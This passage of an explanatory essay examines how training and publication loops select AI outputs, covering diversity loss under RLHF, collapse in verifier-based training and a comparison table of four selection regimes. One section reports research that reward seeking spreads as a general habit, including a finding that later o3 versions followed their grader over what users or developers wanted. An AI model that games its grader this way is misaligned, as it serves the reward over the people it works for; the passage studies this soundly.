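Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people compare each of many pairs of answers. People often disagreed, and reward models matched their ratings less well when they did. Training on a single reward can almost eliminate the outputs a minority prefers. In the earlier example, cartoon fans make 70% of choices and watercolour fans make 30%, and each group finds its favourite ten times as fit. If a developer pools their comparisons, cartoons win 66% of the time, and the rewards differ by 0.68. With β = 0.1, training on these rewards multiplies the ratio of cartoons to watercolours by about 900, so watercolours fall from half the output to about 0.1%. In a publication loop where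 each person chooses among many pictures, watercolours settle at 26%.

Deliberate training can also directly reduce variety in the publication loop. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on Gwern's website, points out that so much ChatGPT text circulates online that even models without RLHF imitate its style. It suggests that developers tolerate the loss of variety because the default answers look better and the loss is visible only across many outputs.

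### When only the result counts

Using verifiers instead of human judgments removes people's preference for the familiar, but it doesn't protect variety. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen and Phi models on math problems with five methods, two of which had penalties like the one in RLHF. In each case, accuracy rose for a while and then dropped abruptly. They argue that training concentrates on one strategy per problem until the model has too few strategies left to solve varied problems. Their proof holds only with high probability and under particular assumptions about the size of training steps, so some runs can avoid the drop.

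The RLHF formula shows why a fixed penalty may not be enough. It multiplies the ratio of two strategies' probabilities by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. With a gap of 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000.

Huang and colleagues' remedy resembles the islands and cells of evolutionary algorithms. Another language model lists different ways to approach each problem. The model being trained then practises each approach separately, and an extra term in the training objective keeps any approach from getting far ahead of the others. This prevented the collapse in their tests and improved scores by up to 13.4 percentage points. A developer could apply a similar balance when selecting published outputs for training, although nobody could impose it on what people publish.

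### Why some traits spread

Reinforcement learning rewards outputs, but it may spread a more general habit behind them. For small steps under the replicator equation, Price's equation gives the rate at which a trait spreads as the covariance between the trait and the reward. A useless habit can therefore spread if it often occurs with good answers.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed a related but more detailed approach in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their Trait Selection Decomposition expresses the training pressures on a trait as measurable quantities, and they tested it on several models and training procedures. One of its predictions is that more varied training, with the same amount of compute, favours strategies that work in many environments. Seeking reward is such a strategy, because every training task has a reward.

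Training on more tasks can favor a general habit over tricks that each work on only one task. Suppose a model gets 200 training updates, spread evenly over its tasks. The habit helps a little on every task, so each update raises its log-odds by 0.1. A trick's log-odds rise by 1 with each update on its one task. With five tasks, each trick gains 40 and the habit gains 20. With 100 tasks, each trick gains only 2, while the habit still gains 20, enough to make it common even if it started at one in a million. The toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to a similar conclusion, that enough variety in training can make up for a habit's initial rarity.

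The evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported teaching versions of OpenAI's o3 that their grader would reward one thing while their users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training followed the grader more. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. The result may depend on the model or on how it was trained, and one failed replication is not enough to tell which.

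The publication loop also covers a very wide range of subjects, so by the same reasoning it should favour traits that make people more likely to post a picture of any subject, such as dramatic lighting, over traits that help only with pictures of butterflies.

### Four ways of selecting outputs

Verifier-based training gives the most control over what counts as success, while the publication loop draws on the widest range of people and requests. The table also includes interactive evolution.

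| | Publication loop | Interactive evolution | Human-feedback training | Verifier-based training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random sampling, users' prompts and edits | Mutation and, in some systems, crossover | Random sampling, prompts chosen by the developer | Many attempts at each task |
| Selector | People who post outputs, then developers' filters | People who pick or rate parents | Usually a reward model based on people's comparisons | A test or program that checks the result |
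| Inheritance | The next model learns from published outputs mixed with other data | Offspring copy their parents' genes with changes | Training adjusts the same model's parameters | Training adjusts the same model's parameters |
| Generation time | Months or years | Minutes for one person, weeks with pooled votes | Many updates per run, months between major releases | Many updates in a run of days or weeks |
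| Protection of diversity | Reference data and differing tastes, mostly unplanned | Branching and archives on some sites | KL penalty, which does little for rare outputs | None by default, but developers can balance strategies |
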